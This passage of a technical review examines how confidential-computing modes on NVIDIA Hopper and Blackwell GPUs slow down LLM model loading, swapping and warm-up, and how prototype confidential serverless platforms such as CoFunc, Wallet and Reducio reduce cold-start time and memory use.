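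Pooling may work less well on some confidential systems. NVIDIA's guide lists CUDA's functions for copying between GPUs or contexts as unsupported on a single confidential GPU and in Protected PCIe, the mode for eight-GPU Hopper servers. The loader's last step may therefore need newer software than the guide covers. In Protected PCIe mode, separate processes can't share GPU memory through CUDA's usual functions, so a loader running in its own process would need another way to pass the weights to the inference engine.

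*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that after several contexts had used a confidential GPU at once, it sometimes ran more slowly until the next reboot, even though it appeared fully busy. One early test showed a 16% slowdown for this reason, when the true slowdown from confidential mode was 2%. Anyone who adopts a pooled loader should check the server's speed after loading as well as the loading time.

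The GPU driver must also stay loaded between programs, which persistence mode ensures. NVIDIA warns that when the last program using the GPU exits, the driver normally shuts down and destroys the keys it shares with the GPU. The GPU then has to reset and erase its memory before new keys can be established. This could happen during startup if a short setup program finishes before the loader begins.

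### How much of the loading time comes from confidential mode?

Copying speed accounts for little of the default loader's 287 seconds. At 11.26 GB/s, one context can copy the model's 59 GiB (about 63.4 GB) in 5.6 seconds, or 2% of that time. With confidential mode off, the same copy would take 1.1 seconds, so the reduced speed adds about 4.5 seconds.

Even the fastest run averaged only 7.6 GB/s, so bandwidth did not limit it. A single context can copy faster than that, and many processes reached 34.18 GB/s, more than four times as fast. At 34.18 GB/s, the copy would take 1.9 seconds. Yin and Wang write that this loader approaches the limit for many processes, but the speed they measured is less than a quarter of it.

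Yin and Wang list a "34x model-load slowdown" among the losses from confidential mode. That figure compares the slowest loader with the fastest, and confidential mode was on in every run, so it doesn't show how long either would take on an unprotected server.

The default loader took almost the same time on both machines, although they had different GPUs, processors and disks. Yin and Wang reasonably take this as a sign that the software was the limit, but the same software may be faster on an ordinary server. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, vLLM loaded an unencrypted model of similar size from memory in 7.6 seconds on an ordinary server. This comparison is rough because the model and server were different. The extra 280 seconds in Yin and Wang's test could come from slow storage, the confidential VM, the encrypted path to the GPU or some combination of these.

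Memory acceptance may have contributed. Misono and colleagues found a 14-second delay for 32 GB in a TDX guest. If that delay grows in proportion to memory size, filling 63.4 GB for the first time would add about 27 seconds.

The 8.36-second result probably also left out some of the usual storage delay. Yin and Wang label it "warm", which suggests an earlier run had left the files in memory. Reading the files from disk would alone take 9.7 seconds at the 6.56 GB/s that Sommer and colleagues measured for unencrypted disk reads in a confidential VM. A newly started server could therefore take longer than 8.36 seconds even with the best loader, and longer still if it had to download and decrypt the weights.

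A paired test would settle how much of the loading time comes from confidential mode. It would load the same model with the same loader on the same machine, once with confidential mode on and once with it off, with empty caches each time. Nobody seems to have published such a result. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* makes this kind of comparison for servers that are already running but explicitly excludes startup. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) lists the overhead of copying data to the GPU, and the difference between warm and cold models, as subjects for future tests. Experiments that repeatedly swap models on one GPU come closer, but they use a server that is already running.

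Most of the B300 results come from single runs, and Yin and Wang no longer had the hardware when they finished the paper. They had more time with the RTX Pro 6000 and repeated more of the tests on it. A single run is enough to establish a difference as large as 8 seconds versus 287, but not one as small as the half-second between the two machines' best times.

Another reason for caution is that several of the researchers work for companies that sell confidential computing: Yin and Wang for Phala, Verma and Drean for Tinfoil, and those who ran the B200 tests for Confidential.ai. The drop in copying speed is well supported because Yang and colleagues, at a university, found it independently, but the loader comparison has not been independently confirmed.

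### Loading several GPUs at once

Each confidential GPU has its own encrypted connection to the processor, so a server with several GPUs can spread the encryption over more cores. If each of eight GPUs receives an eighth of a terabyte at 10 GB/s, the copying takes 12.5 seconds instead of 100. But the server would have to supply the weights at 80 GB/s, far faster than the disk speeds measured in confidential VMs. Storage would determine the loading time unless the weights were already in memory.

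If a server keeps a full copy of the model on each GPU, the loader could send the model to one GPU and copy it from there to another over NVLink, which doesn't pass through the bounce buffer. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s over NVLink between two B300s in the same confidential VM. At that bandwidth, copying GPT-OSS-120B would take an estimated eighth of a second, but their loading test didn't include this copy.

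### Slower kernel launches during engine warm-up

Once the weights are in place, the inference engine runs the model a few times to prepare for real requests. Each run consists of many kernels, small programs that the CPU tells the GPU to launch. In confidential mode, these commands also cross an encrypted path. Each launch on a B200 took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 without it. On a B300, Verma and Drean measured 26 microseconds, compared with 7.4. Launches were slower when one VM had several Blackwell GPUs, taking about 31 microseconds each in an eight-GPU test on the B200 server.

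Once a server is running, it can avoid most of this delay with CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of kernels so that the processor can start them all with one command. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* tested this with a simplified 36-layer model that needed 181 launches to generate one token for each request in a batch:

| Method | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
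|---|---|---|
| Separate launches | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms |
| One CUDA graph | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms |

The engine has to prepare these graphs during startup, and it usually runs the model with separate launches first. In the simplified model, each of these runs takes 3.7 milliseconds longer in confidential mode, so a hundred add about 0.4 seconds. A larger model on eight GPUs might need 2,000 launches per run. If each launch took 31 microseconds instead of 3.45, a hundred runs would take about 5.5 seconds longer.

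These estimates may be too low, because they use the time taken by repeated launches. Yang and colleagues found that a kernel's first launch takes much longer than later ones, and during warm-up the engine launches nearly every kernel for the first time. They also found that a launch can make the driver allocate a new bounce buffer and convert private memory to shared memory. Reserving GPU memory took 5.7 times as long in confidential mode, though this would slow an engine that reserves its cache in a few large blocks less than one that makes many small requests.

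Confidential mode can also interfere with autotuning, in which the engine times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. CUDA's usual timer becomes unreliable, and in the B200 tests it sometimes even returned negative times. The engine might then choose a slow kernel and use it until the next restart. An operator could avoid this by tuning the kernels on an ordinary server with the same GPU and reusing the results. The results should carry over well because calculations inside the GPU run at nearly the same speed in both modes.

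None of these teams timed a complete engine warm-up with confidential mode on and off. The launch times suggest that confidential mode adds less than a second for a small model and perhaps several seconds for a large one, but the slow first launches make this estimate uncertain.

### Direct device encryption

TEE-IO would let Blackwell systems encrypt the link in hardware and do without the bounce buffer. The VM first checks the GPU and then lets it read private memory directly. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect this to be faster but give no figures. TEE-IO requires a compatible processor, suitable firmware and drivers, and support from any switch on the link. In June 2026, Verma and Drean were still waiting for wider software support, including in the Linux kernel. All the Blackwell results above come from systems with bounce buffers, and a search found no model-loading test with TEE-IO.

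If TEE-IO restored the full 55.48 GB/s, one context could copy GPT-OSS-120B in an estimated 1.1 seconds instead of 5.6. The default loader would still need more than 280 seconds, because it spends nearly all its time on other work. A well-designed loader might save more than 4.5 seconds, because it would no longer need a pool of contexts to copy quickly. Most of these savings would disappear on a 10-gigabit network, where the download would take at least 51 seconds and a pipelined loader could copy nearly all of the weights to the GPU during that time.

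## Workload experiments that swap models on one confidential GPU

An operator with several rarely used models may not want to keep a GPU idle for each one. Swapping lets the models share a GPU even if they don't fit in its memory together, an approach that NVIDIA offers in its Run:ai software. The server removes one model and loads another as requests arrive. The VM keeps running throughout, so boot, GPU setup and hardware attestation happen only once, but the loading cost returns with every change of model:

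$$T_{\text{swap}} = t_{\text{unload}} + t_{\text{load}} + t_{\text{init}}$$

Here $t_{\text{unload}}$ is the time to clear the old model, $t_{\text{load}}$ is the loading time as before, and $t_{\text{init}}$ now includes only the engine setup that the server has to repeat. Key release adds time only if the server doesn't already hold the new model's key.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* treats slow copying as a problem only at load time, because the weights stay on the GPU afterward. That is reasonable for a server with one model, but a server that swaps models may load weights every minute. NVIDIA also lists two common ways to share a GPU without swapping as unsupported in confidential mode: Multi-Instance GPU, which divides a GPU into isolated parts, and Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs run on it at once.

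### Three models on one H100

*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports the main published experiment on swapping models in confidential mode. The experiment ran on a VM with one 80 GB H100 and used three language models: Llama-3.1-8B (16.07 GB), gemma-7b (17.07 GB) and granite-7b-base (26.98 GB). The server held one model at a time and kept a separate request queue for each. Every answer was 50 tokens long.

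Each run lasted 20 minutes and used one of three traffic patterns with the same average rate. Gamma traffic had irregular gaps between requests, bursty traffic alternated between busy and idle periods, and ramp traffic rose to a peak and then fell. Requests had to finish within 40, 60 or 80 seconds. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues also tested four strategies for grouping requests into batches:

| Strategy | When the server runs a batch |
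|---|---|
| Best Batch | When the queue reaches the size that gives that model its highest throughput |
| Best Batch + Timer | As above, or when a request has waited too long |
| Select Batch + Timer | When the queue reaches a size chosen from recent traffic and the deadline, or when a request has waited too long |
| Best Batch + Partial Batch + Timer | As Best Batch + Timer, but the server also finishes the loaded model's remaining requests before it swaps |

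Without confidential mode, latency was 20–30% lower and throughput 45–70% higher. Seen from the other side, confidential mode made requests take 25–43% longer and cut throughput by 31–41%. The share of requests that met their deadline also fell, except at the longest deadline:

| Deadline | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| 40 s | 70% | 50% |
| 60 s | 85% | 70% |
| 80 s | Over 90% | Over 90% |

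Loaded models processed requests equally fast with and without confidential mode. Even without it, the GPU spent less than half of each run on inference and most of the rest loading models. Clearing a model took at most 0.01 seconds. Slower loading therefore explains most of the difference between the two modes.

#### How much slower was loading?

Martínez Ibarra and colleagues show the loading times only in a chart and describe them as "significantly higher" in confidential mode. GPU utilisation, which was about 50% higher without confidential mode, allows a rough estimate of the difference. If utilisation was, for example, 45% without confidential mode and 30% with it, and each swap led to the same amount of inference, then every 10 seconds of inference came with about 12 seconds of loading in ordinary mode and 23 in confidential mode, nearly twice as much.

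This estimate is less certain because the paper says in one place that there were slightly more swaps without confidential mode, and in another that the counts were similar. If the counts were equal over runs of equal length, each swap without confidential mode must have served more requests, and loading would have taken only about 1.3 times as long in confidential mode.

Both estimates are far below the difference in copying speed. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that large copies to another H100 ran at 5.83 GB/s in confidential mode and 55.31 GB/s without it. At those speeds, copying the largest of the three models would take 4.6 seconds instead of 0.5. If loading as a whole slowed by a factor of less than two, most of the loading time outside confidential mode must have gone to other work, such as reading files and creating tensors. A better loader might then have made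 loading faster in both modes.

### From slow loading to missed deadlines

A request may have to wait for several models to load before it gets its answer. Suppose the server takes the three models in turn, and a request arrives just after its own model has started a batch. The request must wait for that batch to finish, for the other two models to load and run, and then for its own model to load and run again. With a loading time of $L$ and a batch time of $B$, the wait is

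$$W = 3L + 4B$$

In a hypothetical case where a batch takes 4 seconds and loading takes 6, the longest wait is 34 seconds. If confidential mode raises loading to 10 seconds, the longest wait becomes 46 seconds. The 4 extra seconds per load add 12 seconds to the wait, enough to miss a 40-second deadline but not a 60-second one. The gap between the two modes can therefore disappear at longer deadlines.

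Slow loading also reduces how many requests the server can finish per minute. When requests arrive faster than that, the queues grow and requests wait longer. Bursty traffic had the highest latency and missed the most deadlines in both modes, probably because each burst created a backlog.

#### Smaller batches

Select Batch + Timer met the most deadlines, even though the three strategies based on Best Batch had higher throughput. It limits the batch size to

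$$b < \lambda\,(D - L - B)$$

where $\lambda$ is the recent arrival rate for that model and $D$ is the deadline. The expression in brackets is the time left for collecting requests after the server has set aside time to load the model and run the batch.

If 1.33 requests arrive per second for one model, a batch of 40 takes about 30 seconds to fill. With a 40-second deadline, the first request in the batch has only 10 seconds left. Waiting for a larger batch will miss that deadline, however efficiently the GPU runs the batch. Smaller batches start sooner, so their earliest requests have a better chance of meeting the deadline.

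However, smaller batches need more swaps for the same number of requests, and each swap takes longer in confidential mode. If loading and inference together took 14 seconds instead of 10, the limit in this example would fall from 40 requests to 34, so the server would have to swap more often. Changing the batch size alone may therefore not be enough to meet a short deadline on a busy confidential server. The operator would then have to load the models faster, keep more of them on the GPU or add another GPU.

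### Limits of the experiment

The results apply to a VM that is already running. Boot, attestation and key release happened before the test, if at all, and the loading times exclude the time to start PyTorch, the framework that ran the models, so a cold start would take longer than any of the swaps. The models are public, and the paper mentions no encrypted weight files. A server with secret weights would also have to decrypt them.

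The traffic was synthetic, and its short answers gave the GPU little work between loads. With longer answers, loading would take a smaller share of GPU time. The deadlines were also short for relaxed inference, which Martínez Ibarra and colleagues define as work that can wait from minutes to hours. Even so, over 90% of requests met an 80-second deadline in both modes. For an overnight job, the lost throughput would matter more than the extra waiting time.

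The three models total about 60 GB, so their weights would have fitted together on the 80 GB GPU. That would have left less than 20 GB for running requests, which might have forced the server to use smaller batches, but it would have avoided swapping entirely. Yin and Wang recommend keeping weights on the GPU for this reason. Confidential mode barely reduces the available space, reserving only about 0.7 GB on a B200 with 183 GB of usable memory. The granite model also takes up about four bytes per parameter, twice as many as the Llama model, so storing it in the smaller format would nearly halve the data to load.

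The software dates from 2024 and includes NVIDIA driver version 550, while the Blackwell tests used version 595. No newer study seems to have repeated the experiment. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* cites it but tests only one resident model at a time. IBM Research's *Confidential Computing for Scaling Inference Workloads*, a talk about confidential clusters, also describes loading times as significantly higher, but it may not be independent evidence because two of the experiment's five authors work at IBM Research.

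### Encrypting the next transfer in advance

In November 2024, Tan and colleagues released PipeLLM, an earlier attempt to reduce the overhead of swapping when a single model is too large for its GPU. One test used OPT-66B, whose 132 GB of weights had to pass through an 80 GB H100 a few layers at a time. Confidential mode cut throughput by up to 88.2% because the GPU kept waiting for the CPU to encrypt the next layers.

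PipeLLM encrypts those layers before the program requests them. The counter that protects each channel against replayed messages makes this difficult, because PipeLLM has to predict both what the program will send and when:

1. It recognises weights by the size of the transfer and learns the order in which the program moves them. A model's layers normally follow the same order every time.
2. It encrypts the next pieces on several processor threads, with counter values slightly ahead of the current one to leave room for small transfers in between. The ciphertext stays in the VM's private memory for now.
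3. It blocks changes to the original data, so that any attempt to modify it triggers an alert.
4. When the program requests a transfer, PipeLLM checks that the prediction was right and releases the ciphertext to the GPU. If the counter is still too low, it sends one-byte dummy messages to advance it. If the counter has already passed the predicted value, PipeLLM has to encrypt the data again.

With PipeLLM, the throughput loss fell below 19.6% in the tests that moved weights. In a test that swapped the cache of intermediate results instead, performance dropped by only 8.3% when every prediction of the order was wrong. The dummy messages let the host see that the server is swapping, and Tan and colleagues leave the security effects to future research.

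Today's GPUs reject repeated ciphertext to prevent replay attacks, which rules out the simpler approach of storing the encrypted weights and sending the same ciphertext each time. Tan and colleagues suggest that future GPUs could support safe reuse of ciphertext for data that doesn't change.

#### Is the limit encryption or copying?

Yin and Wang argue that the secure copy channels limit copying more than the processor's encryption speed does. They contrast their approach with PipeLLM, which adds overlap to the encryption path. They found that a running server sometimes works better with less overlap.

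Both results can be true if, as the copying tests suggested, encryption limits a single context and the channels limit many contexts running at once. PipeLLM fits this pattern. When Tan and colleagues took encryption off the critical path, the transfer limit rose from about 6 GB/s to about 40 GB/s, close to Yin and Wang's best results with many processes on a B300.

Transfer size also matters. PipeLLM speeds up only large transfers, whereas the serving slowdown that Yin and Wang studied came mostly from many tiny copies. Nobody appears to have tested PipeLLM on Blackwell, so this explanation still needs a direct check.

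The same idea could help a server that switches between whole models. A scheduler can determine which queue it will serve next, so the server could encrypt that queue's model while the GPU finishes the current batch. At 40 GB/s, the 27 GB granite model would then take about 0.7 seconds to copy instead of 4.6. The server would need another 27 GB of private memory for the ciphertext and spare processor cores to produce it. PipeLLM's published tests don't include this case.

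### Putting a model to sleep

Restarting the inference engine for every swap wastes time even if the weights load quickly. vLLM (2025) offers a sleep mode that frees most of a model's GPU memory but keeps its process running and preserves its CUDA context, compiled kernels and CUDA graphs. Level 1 moves the weights to host memory, while level 2 discards them and reads them from disk again on waking. Both levels discard the cache of intermediate results.

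The vLLM test used two small models on an A100, a GPU that has no confidential mode:

| Method | Time to switch to Qwen3-0.6B | Time to switch to Phi-3-vision |
|---|---|---|
| Full restart | 37.6 s | 58.1 s |
| Level 2 sleep | 0.85 s | 2.58 s |
| Level 1 sleep | 0.26 s | 0.82 s |

Level 2 reads the weights from disk, as a full restart does, so nearly all the time it saves comes from skipping setup work. The server still has to start each model once, which took about 100 seconds for the pair. Larger models took about 3 to 6 seconds to wake from level 1.

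A search found no test of sleep mode on a confidential GPU, but copying speeds give a rough estimate of the swap time. Yin and Wang measured roughly 10 GB/s in each direction on an H200. At that speed, moving one 16 GB model out to host memory and another in would take about 3.2 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds in ordinary mode, but still much less than a restart. Because weights don't change during inference, the server could halve the time by keeping its original copy in host memory and skipping the transfer out.

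Level 1 seems better suited to secret weights. The decrypted weights stay in the VM's private memory, so the server can wake the model without reading the disk, decrypting files or requesting the key again. Level 2 repeats the read and the decryption, and the server must either keep the key or request it again. But level 1 needs a VM with more memory. Based on the boot times measured for VMs without GPUs, an extra 60 GB for the three models in the H100 experiment would add roughly 2 to 5 seconds to each boot.

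Confidential mode also limits how many models can sleep at once, because each sleeping process keeps its CUDA context. NVIDIA's limit on Hopper is 18 contexts, so a loader with a pool of eight would leave room for ten single-context models. Some sleep implementations may also need changes, since NVIDIA doesn't support registering existing host memory for GPU transfers in this mode.

vLLM makes its sleep and wake commands available only in development mode and warns operators to expose them only on trusted networks. On a confidential server, the host controls the network outside the VM, so the scheduler should send these commands from inside the VM or over an authenticated connection. Otherwise, the host could put models to sleep while they are handling requests.

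### GPU checkpoints

A checkpoint saves the state of a running GPU program so it can resume later. NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing* documentation describes a function that can move a process's GPU memory into host memory. Unlike sleep mode, the function could work with many inference engines without changes to each one.

Checkpointing does not currently seem to be an option in confidential mode. In *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, an undated thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported the error "operation not supported", and the reply treated the question as a feature request. The reply also confirmed that live migration, which moves a running VM to another machine, was unsupported, because a malicious provider could move a customer's data to a machine it controls. Restoring a checkpoint inside the same VM would avoid that danger, but the program would still need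 valid keys for its connection to the GPU.

Checkpointing has limits on ordinary servers too. According to *Foundry* (2026), a study of faster cold starts, NVIDIA's checkpointing doesn't support memory shared between processes, so it can't directly handle a model spread across several GPUs. Other systems record a program's calls to the GPU driver and replay them to rebuild its state, but they don't directly restore CUDA graphs. On a confidential GPU, the replayed commands would also have to cross the slower encrypted path. For now, an operator who wants fast swaps in confidential mode would do better to test level 1 sleep than to wait for checkpoints.

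## Prototype serverless platforms built on confidential VMs

Swapping models avoids a new boot by keeping one VM running. Several research teams have applied the same idea to serverless computing, in which a provider runs small programs called functions only when requests arrive. Shi and colleagues note that half of all serverless functions run for less than a second. Booting a confidential VM can therefore easily take longer than running the function.

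### One confidential VM per function

In *Serverless confidential containers* (2024), Segarra, Feldman-Fitzthum and colleagues ran the open-source serverless platform Knative on Confidential Containers, a project that runs unmodified container images inside confidential VMs. Starting one function from an encrypted image, with attestation, took up to 17 seconds. Starting 16 at once took more than three minutes, 20 times as long as on the ordinary version of the platform.

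Booting probably accounts for less than half of the 17 seconds. A default Kata guest takes about 6.3 seconds to boot, and attestation takes about a second on many systems. That would leave roughly 10 seconds for downloading, decrypting and unpacking the image and starting the function. Sabanic and colleagues similarly measured a median cold call of 21.25 seconds on SEV-SNP, although the VM booted in 8.3 seconds.

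Launching the 16 functions together took three minutes, only about a minute and a half less than starting them one after another at 17 seconds each. They must therefore have spent much of that time waiting for a shared resource. On an AMD machine, the security processor would account for only about 5 seconds of the wait, based on the 288 milliseconds per guest that Holmes and colleagues measured. Competition for the network, disk and processor cores is a more likely cause if each VM had to fetch and decrypt its own image.

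According to *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026), Confidential Containers attests the guest operating system but not the contents of the container image, because hashing a large image would take too long. Each VM also needs about 2 GB of memory for its kernel, supporting software and attestation agent.

### Copying a prepared process inside one VM

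Ordinary serverless platforms can avoid booting a VM by restoring a saved copy of it. Shi and colleagues explain that SEV and TDX don't support this yet, and that restoring would be slow even if they did, because the hardware would have to measure and encrypt the memory again.

A platform can keep idle VMs ready, but this takes a lot of memory because each confidential VM has its own encryption key and can't share memory with the others. In the same team's tests, 500 idle microVMs needed 12.5 GB without SEV and 42.5 GB with it. Sabanic and colleagues ran a full Linux guest in each VM and needed about 168 GB for 500 confidential VMs. Their processor had only 509 encryption keys for guests, so it could not have run many more.

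Later designs run many functions inside one confidential VM and start each by copying a prepared process, often called a zygote:

1. The provider boots the VM once. The customer attests the trusted software inside it and sends it the necessary keys.
2. The trusted software loads a template process containing a language such as Python and common libraries, and checks it against the expected hashes.
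3. It makes the template's memory read-only.
4. When a request arrives, it creates a new process that uses the same memory pages as the template, without copying them.
5. If the new process writes to one of these pages, it receives its own copy of that page. The template doesn't change.

This technique, called copy-on-write forking, saves time and memory. It also shortens attestation, because the trusted software can store the template's hash and then only has to hash what is new. In Sabanic and colleagues' Wallet platform, hashing a 60 MB template took about 1.1 seconds, while hashing a function's code and input took about 0.25 milliseconds.

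### CoFunc, Wallet and Reducio compared

Shi and colleagues call their platform CoFunc. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (Sabanic, Misono and colleagues, 2025) described Wallet under its earlier name, Hacher, and reported the same main results. Reducio is the newest of the three platforms.

| | CoFunc | Wallet | Reducio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from a loaded template | Under 15 ms, plus under 2 ms to load the function | 10.3 ms | About 10 ms for a 196 MiB program |
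| Memory | 4.7 MB per empty container | 147 MB shared, plus 60 KB per empty function | 64% less than keeping every template loaded |
| Software that isolates functions | A small kernel of about 20,000 lines | A monitor with more privileges than Linux | A monitor built into the Linux kernel |
| Where Linux runs | Outside the VM, untrusted | Inside the VM, untrusted | Inside the VM, untrusted |
| Tested on | SEV and TDX | SEV-SNP | TDX |

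#### Startup time

All the times in the table assume the VM is running and the right template is already in memory. Wallet's VM takes 12.4 seconds to set up, about 4 seconds longer than a plain SEV-SNP VM, and loading a missing template takes another 2.4 seconds. Accepting 16 GB of memory in advance speeds up later cold starts by 49% but adds 238 seconds to the boot. Wallet's end-to-end tests also exclude hashing time, so a start that has to load a new template would take at least a second longer in practice.

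In CoFunc's tests, loading a face-detection function and its 200 MB library without a template took 657 milliseconds on TDX and 895 on SEV. With a template, this stage took less than 2 milliseconds for every function tested. CoFunc also avoids the queue for AMD's security processor, and it started 200 functions about 100 times as fast as 200 separate SEV microVMs.

On TDX, CoFunc was between 1.06 and 215 times as fast from start to finish as running each function in its own confidential VM. Short functions gained most because startup made up nearly all of their total time.

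#### Memory

Wallet's figures are for empty functions. Functions that did real work each needed 5 to 516 MB on top of the shared memory, so the claim that Wallet uses up to 907 times less memory than separate confidential VMs describes a best case.

Templates also take up a lot of memory when customers use many different functions. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that templates for just 21 Python functions needed about 5 GiB. Reducio therefore keeps some functions only partly prepared:

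- The bare layer holds the basic system libraries and takes about 2 MB.
- The runtime layer adds a language and takes about 9 MB.
- The warm layer adds everything one function needs, and takes from 25 MB to over 700 MB.

Reducio predicts when the next call will arrive and decides how far to prepare each function. In a test based on an hour of Microsoft's Azure traffic, the geometric mean time per call was 384 milliseconds, compared with 322 when every template stayed in memory. The slowest 1% of calls took at least 8.4 seconds, compared with 2.7 with every template in memory. Rarely used functions slowed the most. When every function was weighted equally, regardless of how often it ran, the mean rose from 500 to 1,208 milliseconds. Ramaswamy and colleagues list CoFunc and Wallet as using 2.8 times as much memory as Reducio, but that figure comes from their own platform with every template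 loaded, not from tests of CoFunc or Wallet.

#### Whom the user must trust

CoFunc isolates functions with a new, small kernel. Linux runs outside the VM and manages processor time, memory, files and network traffic. Software inside the VM encrypts network data and checks the hashes of program files, so the customer doesn't have to trust Linux.

Ramaswamy and colleagues object that CoFunc can't protect functions from whoever controls its kernel. This is a problem if the cloud provider wants to run its own serverless software inside the VM with full privileges. If the provider runs CoFunc's published kernel unchanged, however, the customer can verify this through attestation.

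Wallet lets the provider run Linux and its usual serverless software inside the VM. It uses an AMD processor feature that divides a VM into privilege levels, and its monitor runs at the highest. Sabanic and colleagues count about 1.1 million lines of trusted code in Wallet, compared with 4.8 million in an ordinary confidential VM. The user must still trust the company that wrote the function. Before sending private data, the user must also make a test call and check the attestation report it returns, which adds to the first user's wait.

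Reducio achieves a similar separation without special privilege levels or changes to the host. Linux must go through the monitor to change the tables that map a protected process's memory. During a fork, it must also register each page that the new process will share. The monitor allows only read-only sharing between related processes, at the same address. Before the new process runs, the monitor checks that it has as many protected pages as its parent. These checks make a basic fork take about 3.5 times as long, but this adds only milliseconds to each start.

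### Why the simulation gives a median of 489 seconds

Sabanic and colleagues also simulated a large serverless platform using records of Azure traffic, with about 4.1 million calls to 4,000 functions over 30 minutes. The table shows how long calls were delayed:

| Platform | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet | 5 ms | 1.5 s |
| Ordinary VMs | 1.3 s | 33 s |
| Confidential VMs | 489 s | 881 s |

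A confidential VM took only 8.3 seconds to boot in the same team's tests, so nearly all of the 489 seconds must be queueing time. The simulation had 100 machines, each with 32 slots for running functions and room to keep 32 functions warm. If no machine had the called function warm, the call went to a free slot or waited for one. The simulation added the boot time to the function's running time, so a booting VM kept other calls out of its slot.

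Let $\lambda$ be the number of calls per second, $x$ the average running time, $p$ the share of calls that need a new VM, $b$ the boot time and $K$ the number of slots. The platform can keep up only if

$$\lambda\,(x + p\,b) < K$$

With 4.1 million calls in 1,800 seconds and 3,200 slots, each call can occupy a slot for at most about 1.4 seconds on average. Even if the functions took no time to run, the platform would fall behind once more than 17% of calls needed a new confidential VM. With ordinary VMs, which boot in 3.7 seconds, the limit would be 38%. Wallet's 10-millisecond starts take up less than 1% of the 1.4 seconds.

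A steady overload of about 50% would produce delays close to the simulated ones. The wait would grow by half a second every second, so a call halfway through the test would wait 450 seconds and one near the end about 900. This explanation also fits the drop in the 99th percentile for confidential VMs, from 881 seconds with 100 machines to 50 seconds with 150.

The median therefore depends on the test's length and the number of machines as well as the boot time. If the same overload lasted an hour, the median would roughly double. A real provider would add machines or reject some calls long before then. The test still shows that slow starts reduce a platform's capacity, and that even a moderate shortage can turn an 8-second boot into a wait of several minutes.

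The simulation may even have underestimated startup times for confidential VMs. It took its boot times from separate tests of each platform, so it would have missed the extra delay when many VMs start together on one AMD machine.

### Identical pages that the host can't merge

Encryption also reduces the number of instances a provider can keep warm. On an ordinary server, Linux can search the memory of different VMs for identical pages and keep only one copy of each. This saves a lot of memory when many VMs run the same operating system and libraries. Confidential VMs can't share pages this way, because each VM's memory is encrypted with its own key and identical pages look different to the host.

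*Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines*, by Niroula, Shan and Ding, shows the memory use of three small functions, two of which recognise images with ResNet models. The table gives the total memory in gigabytes for four warm instances.

| Function | Four ordinary VMs, merging on | Four ordinary VMs, merging off | Four confidential VMs | One VM with four instances |
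|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello-world | 2.3 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 8 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 4 | 9.2 | 10 | 2.9 |

The loss of merging explains most of the increase, about 5.2 of the extra 6 GB for ResNet-152. The rest comes from the host being unable to easily reclaim memory that a confidential VM no longer needs. A provider that already disables merging would therefore see an increase of only about 10 to 20%.

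With merging, each ordinary VM after the first added about 0.7 GB for ResNet-152, while each confidential VM needed 2.5 GB. If these rates continued, 100 GB would hold nearly 150 warm ordinary VMs but only 40 confidential ones. This is a rough estimate because the tests stopped at four VMs and excluded the memory functions need while running.

Fewer warm instances should mean more cold starts, but Niroula and colleagues inferred this without testing it. The effect would depend on traffic. If a few functions receive most of the calls, a smaller pool may still keep them all warm, but a service with thousands of rarely used functions would have many more cold starts.

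The last column of the table suggests a simpler remedy than a new kernel or monitor, which is to run several instances of the same function in one VM and separate them with ordinary containers. Niroula and colleagues found that creating a container took about as long in a confidential VM as in an ordinary one. They could shorten this time by removing some of the barriers between containers. For example, reusing another container's network setup saved about 50 milliseconds. Removing these barriers is safe only if the instances trust one another.

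Losing page merging matters less for a large model server, because the weights normally sit in GPU memory, where it doesn't apply. It would matter if several confidential VMs on one machine each kept a copy of the same model in host memory, ready to load. Two copies of a 60 GB model would take up 120 GB, because the host could not merge them.

### What a prepared snapshot could save a large model

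None of these platforms has run a large model on a GPU. Ramaswamy and colleagues exclude GPUs from Reducio's design, and Shi and colleagues leave them to future work. The largest template in Wallet's tests was 691 MB, while the weights of GPT-OSS-120B are about 90 times as large.

The simplest extension would keep a template with decrypted weights in the VM's private host memory, much as level 1 sleep does, and let every new process share those weights. The server would then accept memory for the weights only once. In CoFunc, adding 2 MB of private memory took 370 microseconds on TDX and 112 on SEV. At those rates, adding enough memory for GPT-OSS-120B would take about 11 seconds on TDX and 3 on SEV.

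Storing the template's hash would save even more time, because a new process could reuse it. Wallet's prototype hashes about 55 MB per second because it doesn't use the processor's special instructions for hashing, so hashing GPT-OSS-120B would take about 19 minutes. At the 1 GB/s that Sommer and colleagues measured in a confidential VM, it would take about a minute.

A forked process can't use its parent's CUDA context, so each new process would still have to create its own. In Yin and Wang's tests, creating a context took about 0.65 seconds, and copying GPT-OSS-120B through one context would take another 5.6 seconds. Starting a server process from such a template might therefore take 6 or 7 seconds, plus the time to initialise the engine. That is much slower than the 10 milliseconds that small functions need, but still faster than loading the model from encrypted files.

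#### Keeping the snapshot in GPU memory

New processes could avoid the remaining copy by using weights already on the GPU. CUDA has no equivalent of a copy-on-write fork for GPU memory, but the processes only need to read the weights, so they could share one copy and keep their own caches of intermediate results. CUDA's usual functions let separate processes share memory on ordinary GPUs, but not in Protected PCIe mode.

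Inference engines already achieve much the same result with one process, which loads the weights once and answers many users, so a new user doesn't need a new process. Starting a separate process for each user would mainly isolate the users from one another.

A snapshot would be more useful for adding GPUs, since the server could quickly copy the weights over NVLink to another GPU in the same confidential VM. Copying them over NVLink to a GPU in another VM would require a secure way to share data between the VMs.

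#### Isolation lost by sharing

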